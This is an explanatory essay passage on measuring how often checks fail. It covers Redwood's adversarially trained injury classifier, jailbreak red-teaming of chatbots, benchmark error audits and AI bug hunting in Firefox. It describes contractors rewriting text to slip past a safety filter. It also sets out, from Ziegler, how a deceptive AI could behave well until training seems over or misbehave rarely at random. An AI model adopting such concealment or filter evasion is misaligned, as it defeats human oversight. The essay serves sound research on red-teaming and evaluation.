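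The classifier gave each snippet a probability of being injurious. If the probability was above a threshold, the filter rejected the language model's continuation, and the model generated another until one passed. The team set the threshold at about 0.2%, so the filter rejected even snippets to which the classifier gave a very low probability. As a result, it rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, but this barely reduced the quality of the text. Raters preferred filtered continuations to unfiltered ones about 49% of the time. A story can continue in many equally good ways, so the model can always try another continuation. But an employer would probably notice the loss if a critic stopped a quarter of all sound plans.

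The team then attacked the classifier and retrained it on the results, which is called adversarial training. Contractors first wrote injurious snippets from scratch while watching the classifier's score, producing 1,492 examples. GPT-3, a much larger language model from OpenAI, generated 12,514 paraphrases of these. For the last and strongest attack, contractors used a rewriting tool that gave them an injurious snippet and highlighted the words that most affected the score. Clicking a word listed plausible replacements, ordered by how much each would lower the score. The contractors had to lower the score while keeping the injury in the text, and other contractors then judged whether the snippet still described an injury.

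In the terms used so far, the language model is the proposer, the classifier is the critic, the contractors with the tool are the third team, and the people who checked their snippets are the judge. But the contractors wrote or rewrote their own snippets instead of attacking ones from the language model that had passed the classifier, which puts them partly in the proposer's place. Ziegler and colleagues allowed this because a future AI system might deliberately try to get past its filter, and they wanted to expose weaknesses that the current language model would never exploit. They also used the contractors' findings to train the critic but left the proposer unchanged, so the risk of overfitting moves to the critic, which may have learned the contractors' habits.

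### How often the filter failed

To measure failures on ordinary text, the team drew 100,033 new snippets at random. Two people labelled each one, and a third settled disagreements. They found 2,447 injurious snippets, or 2.4%. The original classifier, which had not yet trained on any attacks, missed 2 of them, a miss rate of 0.08%. The team could measure this rate directly, rather than estimate it from a third team's findings, because people had read the snippets the classifier stopped as well as those it passed.

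A user of the system would care more about how often the filtered output contains an injury. Counting injuries among the passed snippets underestimates this rate if the classifier errs more often on violent scenes. In such a scene, the language model may have to try 20 sentences before one passes, and each try gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. The researchers therefore gave more weight to scenes where few sentences pass, so a snippet from a scene where only one sentence in 20 passes counts 20 times.

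With this correction, about 0.003% of the system's output, or roughly one sentence in 30,000, contained an injury. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.007%, but Ziegler and colleagues thought this was too narrow, because a few missed snippets with high weights could have raised the estimate substantially.

Most of the misses were also debatable. The team tested four versions of the classifier on the same snippets, and the versions missed four different snippets in total. The researchers considered only one of these clearly injurious.

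### How long a failure took to find

The same classifier did much worse against people who were trying to fool it. Contractors with the rewriting tool needed an average of 13 minutes for each success, counting time spent on failed attempts. Once the classifier had gone through adversarial training, they needed 26 minutes. To keep the comparison fair, the team randomly assigned each contractor a version of the classifier each day, without saying which.

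| | Injurious snippets missed, of 2,447 | Injuries in filtered output | Minutes per success with the tool | Minutes per success without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 2 | 0.0030% | 13 | 20 |
| After adversarial training | 2 | 0.0022% | 26 | 44 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the search time but had no measurable effect on the failure rate. But the random test was too small to rule out an improvement. If training had cut the expected number of misses from two to one, there would still have been about a one-in-four chance of seeing two or more.

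Ziegler and colleagues also tested each version of the classifier on the snippets written to fool the other versions. The final classifier stopped more of the snippets aimed at earlier versions than those versions stopped of each other's. Snippets aimed at the final classifier fooled the earlier versions nearly as well as they fooled the final one. The training had therefore removed some weaknesses without creating many new ones, and most of those that remained were old.

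Search times depend heavily on who is searching. In an informal trial, one contractor found a failure every 20 minutes with the tool but only one in three and a half hours without it. That is a tenfold difference, compared with less than twofold in the table. The tenfold figure is not very reliable, because it comes from one person who had a single success without the tool.

They also depend on the judge. With the tool, the same contractor submitted a snippet every 7 minutes, but the judges confirmed an injury in only about one in three. Counting submissions instead of confirmed findings would have made the classifier look nearly three times as easy to beat.

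### Why neither number gives the other

Redwood estimated that finding one failure by random sampling would cost about $10,000, since people would have to label some 30,000 snippets at about 33 cents each. Finding one with the rewriting tool took 13 minutes and cost about $8, roughly a thousandth as much.

A reader objected that the comparison was unfair because contractors without the tool would also do much better than random sampling, and the team agreed. Contractors needed 20 minutes without the tool, which would cost about $12 at the same hourly rate. Nearly all of the thousandfold saving therefore comes from searching deliberately rather than from the tool.

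Even after allowing for this, the two costs would measure different things. The $10,000 is the cost of finding a failure that the language model produces in ordinary use, and the $8 is the cost of having a contractor construct one. To turn the 13 minutes into a failure rate, the team would need to know how often the language model writes sentences like the contractor's. The contractor would have needed the same 13 minutes whether the model writes one in every hundred thousand continuations or practically never.

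The failure rate isn't enough to predict the search time either, because search time depends on whether the failures follow a pattern a person can guess. Suppose one filter passes any injury described with a certain rare word, which happens once in ten million continuations. Finding a failure by sampling would cost over $3 million at 33 cents a snippet, but a contractor who guesses the word can produce as many failures as they like. Suppose a second filter fails ten thousand times as often, once in a thousand continuations, but with no pattern that anyone can see. Sampling would find a failure for about $330, and a contractor could do no better by searching, so the second filter would be much harder to beat on purpose.

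If nobody is trying to get past Redwood's filter, only its failure rate matters, and that rate implies about 30 injuries in a million continuations. The search time matters more when the filter is under attack.

Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, connected the two measures to two ways an AI system could hide bad intentions. In an interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, he said such a system could behave well until something made it clear that training was over. A directed search for unusual inputs might expose this. A system that could not tell training from use could instead misbehave at random, so rarely that it probably never would in training but probably would at some point in a much longer period of use. Random sampling measures that kind of risk, but it takes more samples as failures become rarer.

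If the employer in the earlier example learns that the third team needs 13 hours per flaw, he knows how much work a team like this one needs to find a flaw, but not how many of his passed plans are flawed. To estimate that, he still needs to count the flaws in a random sample of passed plans.

### The team's second thoughts

A few months later, writing as dmz in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]* (2022), Ziegler said that the tone of the original announcement had been "too positive" and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression of what it had achieved. The team had aimed for a system that never produced an injury as far as anybody could tell. But random sampling still found failures, adversarial training had not reduced their rate, and the filter still passed some blatant injuries.

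Nate Thomas, one of the paper's authors, had found one of these in about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool. In a gentle scene about a garden, a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, after uttering a string of unrelated words about patrol vehicles and night-time spying. The classifier gave this a 0.10% probability of being injurious, which was low enough to pass. The language model seems very unlikely to write that sentence in ordinary use, so the example adds almost nothing to the failure rate, but it does show how badly the classifier could go wrong.

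Most of the contractors' findings were far milder. In a typical one, a character's remark implies that somebody had slit a throat the day before. The contractors were told to push the score as low as they could while keeping the snippet injurious, so they found mostly borderline cases. The 26 minutes in the table is therefore mostly the time needed to find a debatable injury. Thomas, one of the researchers, took 40 minutes to find an undeniable injury, which suggests that finding one did not take much longer, though this was a single attempt.

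The classifier may also have improved less than the doubled search time suggests. dmz suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of this particular attack. The team could not rule out this overfitting, because it had measured progress with the same kinds of attack used in training. The original paper had already acknowledged that the team had no satisfactory way to test the classifier against arbitrary attacks.

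Contractors also used a few simple tactics repeatedly. The first success with a new trick may take hours and the next twenty only minutes each, so the average time per success is a poor guide to how long it would take to discover another kind of failure. The team updated the classifier only once during the tool-assisted attack. Retraining it after every small batch of attacks might have blocked each trick sooner and forced the contractors to look for others.

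A follow-up check suggested that the filter resisted attacks mainly because its threshold was so strict. With a threshold of 50% instead of about 0.2%, the classifier would have passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites held out of training, although most of them were injurious. The model was too small to learn much from about 6,000 examples. Partly for this reason, the team did not think it had shown that adversarial training fails. A larger model, or contractors told to find the most blatant injuries, might have produced a better result.

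### Measuring attackers' effort since 2025

Since 2025, researchers have also used attackers' time to measure how well chatbots resist misuse, but they set the attackers a harder task. Redwood's contractors had to get one sentence past a filter, while many recent attackers look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a chatbot to answer many kinds of harmful requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on filters against such attacks, reports "thousands of hours of red teaming" in its subtitle. Some of the attackers came through a bug-bounty platform run by HackerOne, which connects organisations with outside security testers.

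The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long an expert needs to find a universal attack, one that makes a model comply with a high proportion of harmful requests. In its 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that a jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one as on the other. This measure avoids one of Redwood's problems, since an attack that works across many requests is harder to dismiss as a borderline case. It still measures difficulty for a particular group of experts, and others might be faster. AISI also found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, including the more resistant of these two.

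## Benchmark problems that passed expert review and were checked again

A benchmark is a set of problems with known answers that developers use to score AI systems. People who look for errors in a benchmark work on material that somebody else wrote and a reviewer already passed. This is closer to the job Christiano gave the third team than what Redwood's contractors did, because they wrote or rewrote the snippets they attacked. The author of a problem is the proposer, the expert who reviews it is the critic, and whoever checks it again after it enters the benchmark is the third team.

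Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, built a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath. When mathematicians rechecked some of its problems in 2024, they found errors in about 5%. After an AI-assisted review in 2026, Epoch corrected or removed 42% of the problems.

### Two reviews by mathematicians

More than 60 mathematicians helped create FrontierMath, and OpenAI paid for it. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve. Each answer is a large number or some other mathematical object, and a program compares it with the answer key. If the key is wrong, or the question leaves out a condition, a model can do the mathematics correctly and still get no credit.

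*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Epoch then arranged second reviews of a random subsample, and about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this to the error rate of ImageNet, a widely used labelled image dataset, and said they would expand the expert reviews and a scheme that pays people for finding errors.

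Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the original estimate as 7%. It counts a problem as erroneous if its statement is fatally ambiguous or if its answer key or answer-checking program has a fault. By October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems but used 10% as a cautious figure.

### The review of 2026

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged "fatal errors in about a third of problems". It believed most of the flags were valid and planned a thorough human review before releasing new scores. Version 2 came out on 12 June, and the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the corrections and removals by tier. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is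 research-level mathematics.

| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Share corrected or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Epoch removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 but only 5 of the 128 in the lower tiers, perhaps because research-level problems are harder to fix.

The review covered the whole benchmark, so the 42% isn't extrapolated from a sample. It is a false omission rate, the share of problems passed by the first reviewers that were flawed. Those reviewers' miss rate is unknown because the changelog doesn't include the number of flawed problems they rejected or sent back.

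The final figure is higher than the one-third of problems that the AI-assisted review had flagged in May. That review was still going on, so it may have flagged more problems later, or the human reviewers may have found other errors themselves. The published totals don't show how much of the work the AI did.

### Why 5% became 42%

Bad luck in sampling is a poor explanation for the gap between the 2024 announcement's error rate of 1 in 20 and the 42% figure. The announcement doesn't give the size of the random subsample, so nobody can compute a confidence interval from it. But the sample can't have been very small, because a single error gives a rate of 1 in 20 only if there are about 20 problems. One error in 20 gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.1% to 25%, and five in 100 gives 1.6% to 11%. Neither interval reaches 42%. If 42% of the problems had errors that the second reviewers could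 see, a random sample of 20 would contain at most one such problem about once in 3,500 tries. Even if the sample was only 15 problems with one error, which would fit the later figure of 7%, the chance is about 1 in 300.

The benchmark also grew after the second reviews, and the newer problems could have had more errors. Tier 4 can't explain the increase, because it had a lower share of errors than the other tiers. If half of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 already existed in 2024 and 5% of those had errors, about 80% of the other half must have had errors to bring the total to 43%. Such a large drop in quality would be surprising, since the benchmark's makers had just promised more review.

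A change in what counts as an error is harder to dismiss. The 2024 reviewers counted errors "requiring correction", and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the ones fixed in version 2 as "small but critical". Both descriptions fit a fault that could cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, but reviewers can still disagree about which faults qualify. A mathematician who knows the field may supply a missing condition without noticing the gap, while a stricter reader would count the problem as ambiguous.

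There is some evidence that models could solve some of the 42% of problems despite their errors. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled all its runs from many models and found that 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 had been solved at least once. The version 2 changelog implies that about 57% of the problems in those tiers had no error. If an error always prevented a model from scoring, the models of October 2025 would together have solved practically every sound problem. That is hard to believe when the best single run scored 29%. More likely, they also scored on some of the faulty problems, either because the intended meaning was clear enough or because they made the same mistake as the problem's author.

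Other faults did lower models' scores. Epoch AI reports that all scores are higher on version 2, although the ranking of models is similar.

Reviewer strength probably explains most of the gap. A second reviewer in 2024 could either solve a problem from scratch, which might take days, or read the author's solution and see whether it looked right. Reading is much quicker, but it invites the reviewer to accept whatever the author assumed. AI systems weren't much help at the time, since the best of them solved less than 2% of the problems. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was solving 87% of the corrected problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% of those in Tier 4. A model that good produces its own answer to nearly every problem, and wherever its answer differs from the key, a reviewer has somewhere to look. (Epoch's notices don't describe how the AI-assisted review worked, so this is a guess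 at the mechanism.)

If both reviews used the same standard, the second reviewers in 2024 found only about one in eight of the flawed problems, or one in six using the 7% figure. They were mathematicians checking other mathematicians' work, so they would tend to miss the same flaws as the first reviewers. This correlation also makes estimates from two similar third teams unreliable.

If the subsample really was random, the published record rules out sample size as the explanation for the gap, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers were too weak or the definition of an error changed. Epoch could find out by comparing the second reviewers' notes on the 2024 subsample with the changes in version 2. A fault the reviewers noticed but let stand would mean the definition had changed, while one they never noticed would mean they were too weak. The definition seems unlikely to explain the entire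 gap, because mathematicians asked to look for errors would have had to see faults in more than a third of the problems and decide that none needed correcting, even though a program marks the answers.

The low error estimate affected Epoch AI's conclusion. In the 2025 newsletter, Epoch estimated that repeated runs of existing models would solve at most 70% of the problems, set aside 10% for errors, and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably out of reach. If 43% is set aside for errors instead of 10%, the same subtraction gives a negative number.

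Even 42% may be too low, since nobody has published a detection rate for the 2026 review. If the review found 80% of the flawed problems, more than half of the original benchmark was flawed and about 37 flawed problems are still in it. As of 17 November 2026, the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) showed no corrections after version 2. That is only mildly reassuring, because a changelog leaves out errors that nobody has found and fixed.

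### SWE-bench Verified and the problems that models failed

OpenAI's audit of a coding benchmark produced a larger percentage than Epoch's review, but the auditors had chosen problems they had reason to suspect.

SWE-bench takes its problems from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the text of the report and the code as it was before the fix, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers screen 1,699 of these problems for unfair tests and unclear descriptions, with three engineers working independently on each. The 500 selected problems became SWE-bench Verified.

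The later audit appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found material faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

- In 49 problems, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem from a code-checking tool named Pylint required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description.
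- In 26 problems, the tests checked for things that the description never asked for. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- Another 7 problems had faults of other kinds.

OpenAI's audit found that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed. The Decoder, a news site, reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed, but that rate applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, not to the 362 it didn't examine. The whole benchmark would have a rate of 59%, or about 297 flawed problems, only if the unaudited problems were flawed at the same rate as the audited ones.

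The unaudited problems are probably flawed less often. A test that rejects correct solutions makes a problem hard to pass, so such tests should be more common among the problems o3 kept failing. If a tenth of the unaudited problems are flawed, the benchmark has about 118 flawed problems in total, or 24%.

But auditing problems because models fail them tends to miss tests that are too lax. If an incomplete fix can pass, models will solve the problem consistently and nobody will select it for an audit. Models can also pass an unfair test if they have seen the solution before. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its researchers had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release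 notes.

Unlike FrontierMath, this case also allows a rough lower bound on the critic's miss rate. The 2024 screening left out 1,199 problems. Even if every one of those was flawed, the engineers passed at least 82 of 1,281 flawed problems, or about 6%. The true miss rate is higher if some of the excluded problems were sound or if some of the 362 unaudited problems are flawed.

Epoch AI called the benchmark's error rate "relatively low" in an earlier review, but its current *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed".

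### SWE-bench Pro

In February OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. In July 2026 it audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew the advice.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a check of all 731 public tasks in the benchmark. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken. Two groups then examined those 286 in depth. In the first, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This group judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task, and they judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. OpenAI has an interest in the result because its models are among those that lose marks on broken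 tasks.

Both percentages are shares of all 731 tasks, so the rate of broken tasks among suspicious items is not generalised to the rest. But they are accurate only if the filter missed no broken tasks. If a tenth of the 445 tasks it let through are also broken, the engineers' figure rises from 34% to 40%.

The two groups judged the same material, but their totals differed by 49 tasks, so the choice of judge changed the result by seven percentage points. They differed most over tests that check too little. This was the engineers' most common complaint, which they raised about 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents and the researcher.

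The benchmark's scores also show the risk of assuming that a solved problem is sound. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, which leaves 144 failures. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, the top model must have passed at least 105 of them, and an audit of only its failures would have missed those.

### An AI checker on published research papers

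The benchmark auditors did not report how many faults they missed. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *To Err Is Human*, a study of published AI research. They built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers that had passed peer review, drawn at random from two leading AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and a journal, TMLR.

The checker looks only for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula, an invalid step in a proof or a table that contradicts the text. One copy of GPT-5 lists possible mistakes. Another removes false alarms and marks any mistake that could change a result or mislead a reader as "potentially substantive". The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers. It reported at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS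 papers and 36% of the TMLR papers.

Most of the mistakes were minor. Peer reviewers aren't expected to catch every wrong figure number, so the potentially substantive mistakes are a fairer measure of what they missed. Some of those were severe. In one paper, the checker objected to a step in the proof of a theorem about graph neural networks, and a human reviewer then constructed two small graphs that showed the theorem itself was false. In another, a mistake in probability theory invalidated three of the four main theoretical results.

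Bianchi and colleagues tested how often the checker was right by randomly selecting 60 papers from those with at least one potentially substantive mistake and reviewing all 316 of the checker's claims about them by hand. They confirmed 263, or 83%. Many of the false alarms came from the software that converted the papers to text. In one case it dropped a square root sign, and the checker flagged the resulting formula.

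Only about 27% of the 2,500 papers had a potentially substantive flag, so the judges reviewed no claims about the other 73%, where the checker may have been wrong more often. The judges had also built the checker. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as substantive and the judges marked 86, but only 62 were marked substantive by both.

To measure the detection rate, the researchers took five of their own published papers and made three altered copies of each, with six planted mistakes per copy. The 90 mistakes ranged from simple miscalculations to errors that only someone with advanced mathematics would notice. The researchers ran the checker three times on every copy, and on average it found 60% of the mistakes. It did best on formulas (67%) and worst on references to the wrong figure or equation (54%).

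With both rates, a reader can correct the raw count as the employer corrected his six findings. Of 4.7 claimed mistakes per paper, 83% are real, which leaves 3.9. If those are 60% of the total, the average paper contains about 6.5. This assumes that the 83% holds for all papers and that planted mistakes are as hard to find as natural ones. Harlan Mills's critics doubted the second assumption for software defects, though these researchers at least planted some difficult mistakes.

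The number of claimed mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Authors may have become more careless, or overworked reviewers may have caught fewer mistakes, and we can't tell which by counting mistakes in accepted papers.

An average detection rate can also hide a kind of flaw that the checker never finds. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, because they found partly different errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Bianchi and colleagues' categories cover statements that are wrong, so their 60% detection rate is weak evidence of how well the checker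 would notice missing information.

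## AI attackers on reviewed work: Firefox's code and GiveWell's grant analyses

An AI attacker can produce objections much faster than people can check them, so its value depends heavily on how people confirm them. Mozilla used AI models to look for security flaws in the code of its Firefox web browser, which its developers had reviewed and tested for years. GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities and directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to the most cost-effective ones, asked AI models to criticise the analyses behind its grants. Mozilla could confirm most findings by running the code, but GiveWell's researchers had to judge each objection themselves, and they dismissed about 85%.

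### Two rounds on Firefox

Firefox's developers are the proposer. The critic is every check the code had already passed, including human review and fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to make it crash. The AI models are the third team, and Mozilla's engineers are the judge.

The first round used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's researchers started with the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, then worked with Mozilla to search the rest. The search covered nearly 6,000 files and produced 112 reports, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, 22 of the bugs affected security, 14 of them high-severity, and Firefox 148 included the fixes.

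Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) describes the other 90 reports as non-security issues such as crashes and logic errors, and Mozilla fixed most of those too. So about 20% of all the reports identified security flaws, and nearly all identified real bugs.

The second round used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, contained fixes for 271 security flaws that this model had identified. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) breaks them down by severity:

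| Severity | Flaws | What the rating means |
|---|---|---|
| High | 180 | Normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw |
| Moderate | 80 | Would be high, but the victim must take unusual and complex steps |
| Low | 11 | Annoying, but far from harming the user |

Mozilla also published a small, somewhat arbitrary sample of its recent bug reports. One bug was 15 years old and another was 20, so both had survived many rounds of review and fuzzing.

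Mozilla gives a high rating to certain kinds of memory error because it assumes that somebody could exploit them with enough effort. It generally doesn't test whether a flaw would work in a real attack, which saves time for fixing bugs and avoids dismissing a dangerous one. The 180 are therefore confirmed memory errors and similar faults, but they haven't all been shown to work in an attack. Firefox also has several layers of defence, and an attacker usually needs to combine flaws to get through them, so a flaw with a high rating may not be enough on its own to take over a computer.

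### Running a test before reporting

In Mozilla's early experiments with AI code review, models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read risky code and reported what looked wrong, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical on a large scale.

The newer system can test whether a suspected bug is real. Mozilla built a harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, on top of its existing fuzzing equipment. The harness assigns the model a file and prompts it, in essence, with "there is a bug in this part of the code, please find it". The model forms a hypothesis, writes a test case and runs it. If the test doesn't produce the predicted fault, the model keeps working. Other parts of the pipeline remove duplicates and pass the findings to engineers, who assess and fix them.

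Telling an AI attacker that a bug exists would normally encourage it to invent one, but this does little harm here because the model also has to make the program fail. For memory errors, a tool called AddressSanitizer monitors the running program and reports misuse of memory. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026) that the team had seen fewer than 15 false positives in total.

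Mozilla's count of its April fixes gives a rough idea of that share. It fixed 423 security bugs that month: the 271, another 41 reported by outsiders, and 111 that it found internally. Roughly a third of the 111 came from Mythos Preview in other releases, and another third from other models in the same pipeline. The pipeline therefore found about 345 real flaws, so 15 false reports would be about 4% of the total. This leaves out suspicions that the model tested and dropped. A reader commenting on *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) asked how many there had been before filtering, but Mozilla's posts give no figure.

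Some false positives still passed the automatic test, mostly because the model had changed some precondition, for example by switching on a setting meant only for testing. The program really did fail, but not in circumstances that matter to a user. The automatic test can't make that distinction, so somebody still has to decide which circumstances count.

### Objections to the count

Firefox 150's security advisory credited Claude with only three CVEs, which are identifiers in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* inferred that many of the 271 were probably minor or didn't qualify for a CVE of their own.

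Mozilla's later breakdown contradicts this, since it lists two thirds of the 271 bugs as high severity. Mozilla groups bugs it finds internally under shared entries, and three of those entries in Firefox 150 covered a total of 316 bugs. The three entries credited to Claude were for bugs that Anthropic had reported separately, months earlier. The small number of entries results from how Mozilla groups bugs and doesn't indicate how serious they were.

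A better objection is that the two rounds differed in more than the model. News reports presented the rise from 22 to 271 vulnerabilities, about twelvefold, as the difference between two models. But Anthropic had started the first search in one part of the browser with its own method, while the second used a harness that Mozilla had built and improved in the meantime, running on many machines at once. Mozilla credits both better models and better techniques. It had also used Opus 4.6 in its own harness and found what it calls "an impressive amount" of previously unknown vulnerabilities, which the figure of 22 doesn't include.

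Mozilla could separate the two causes by running both models in the same harness, on the same version of the same files, with the same computing budget. Without such a test, we can attribute the twelvefold increase only to the third team as a whole, including its tools.

The 271 flaws also aren't enough to calculate the critic's miss rate. Mozilla used human judgement and automated signals to choose where to search, rather than searching at random, and nobody has counted the flaws that reviewers and fuzzers stopped over the years.

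### Mozilla's claim that the defects are finite

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* ends by predicting that defects are finite and that it is becoming possible to find them all. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the developer knows about it.) Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, gives two reasons. Mozilla had found no category or complexity of flaw that humans could find and the model couldn't, and it had seen no flaw from the model that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. He concludes that AI will not keep uncovering new kinds of flaw that humans can't understand, because people designed Firefox in modules that people can reason about.

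The first half of the prediction is true of any fixed version of a program, but the second half is much harder to support. Jacobs reports in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150* that Holley told Wired the new tools cover "the full space of vulnerability-inducing bugs", as far as Mozilla could tell. But comparing the model's discoveries with human ones can't reveal a flaw that both overlook. A tool that can find every kind of flaw may also still miss some instances, just as a person who can spot any kind of spelling mistake will still miss some in a long book.

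Firefox also keeps changing. Holley acknowledged in the post that AI-written code could make programs harder for people to understand, and that flaws might then grow more complex as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Two weeks later, Mozilla's engineers wrote that they had not yet found all the latent bugs.

### What a plateau in findings would show

If Mozilla keeps searching and finds fewer flaws each time, is Firefox running out of them?

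Suppose a program contains 500 flaws, and a particular attacker could eventually find 300 of them. Each search finds half of the findable flaws that remain, and the developers fix them before the next search. The attacker finds 150, then 75, then about 38, then 19. The first two counts are enough to estimate the findable total, by squaring the first and dividing by the difference between them: 150² ÷ (150 − 75) = 300. The estimate is correct, but the counts would be the same if the other 200 flaws didn't exist.

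A plateau shows that this attacker is running out of flaws it can find, but only if the effort and the code stay the same. Both change from month to month, so monthly totals of fixes don't meet that condition. Firefox had 20 to 30 security fixes in each month of 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. More than 100 people contributed code to the April effort. A later fall could mean that Mozilla had fewer flaws to fix, or only that it assigned fewer engineers to fixing them.

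When an attacker stops finding many new bugs, a new attacker can test whether few remain or the old one was missing them. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, is an example. Stenberg (2026), its founder and lead developer, describes in *curl up 2026 summary* and an earlier post on the same blog how somebody with access to Mythos scanned curl's code for him. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months. The Mythos report, which he received on 6 May, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three were false positives about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug.

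Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing", although he praised AI code analysers in general and noted that the report also described about twenty ordinary bugs well. The single vulnerability Mythos found in curl was a poor guide to how many remained. By the end of May, the project had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication, a record for one release, as outside researchers using AI sent in more than one report a day.

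The contrast with Firefox doesn't show which project is more secure, because curl has about 176,000 lines of code and Firefox has millions. The curl scan's models also confirmed candidates by rereading the source code, while Mozilla's harness required a failing test. That difference may explain why four of the five vulnerabilities confirmed in curl were not real.

Researchers kept finding flaws in Firefox after April. Mozilla (2026) credits several outside researchers with finding high-impact flaws fixed in July's Firefox 153, and its advisory for August's Firefox 154 credits a researcher at OpenAI with finding others. At the end of October, TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reported fixes for 167 flaws found with OpenAI's tools. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026)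 followed on 7 November, and those 81 may be among the 167.

Either Mythos missed these flaws in April, or it never searched that code, or developers introduced them afterwards. Mozilla could find out by checking when each flaw entered the code. If many of the 167 were already in the files when Mythos searched them, it would be hard to argue that the tools covered everything.

An attacker's failure to find anything is more informative when there is evidence that it tried. Mozilla's logs contain many attempts to escape the browser's protective sandbox by a route that outside researchers had used in earlier years. All failed because Mozilla had since changed the design to block that route. This is better evidence than a falling count because it explains why one kind of attack no longer works.

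### GiveWell's 15%

A crash can confirm a bug in Firefox, but GiveWell had no similar check for objections to its analyses. These analyses estimate how much good a grant will do, and an objection might be that a trial took place in unusual conditions or that the funded program will discourage other investment. Testing such an objection could take months of research.

GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes an experiment that ran from May to September 2025. One AI model searched the academic literature and wrote a summary of 15 to 20 pages. A second model read the summary alongside GiveWell's published report and internal documents, and looked for weaknesses. It was instructed to list 20 to 30 possible critiques, check whether the report already addressed each one, estimate how much it mattered and select the best 15. GiveWell's grantmaking teams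 and other researchers then reviewed those 15.

| Area | Critiques generated | Worth considering further | Of those, new to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorinating drinking water | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
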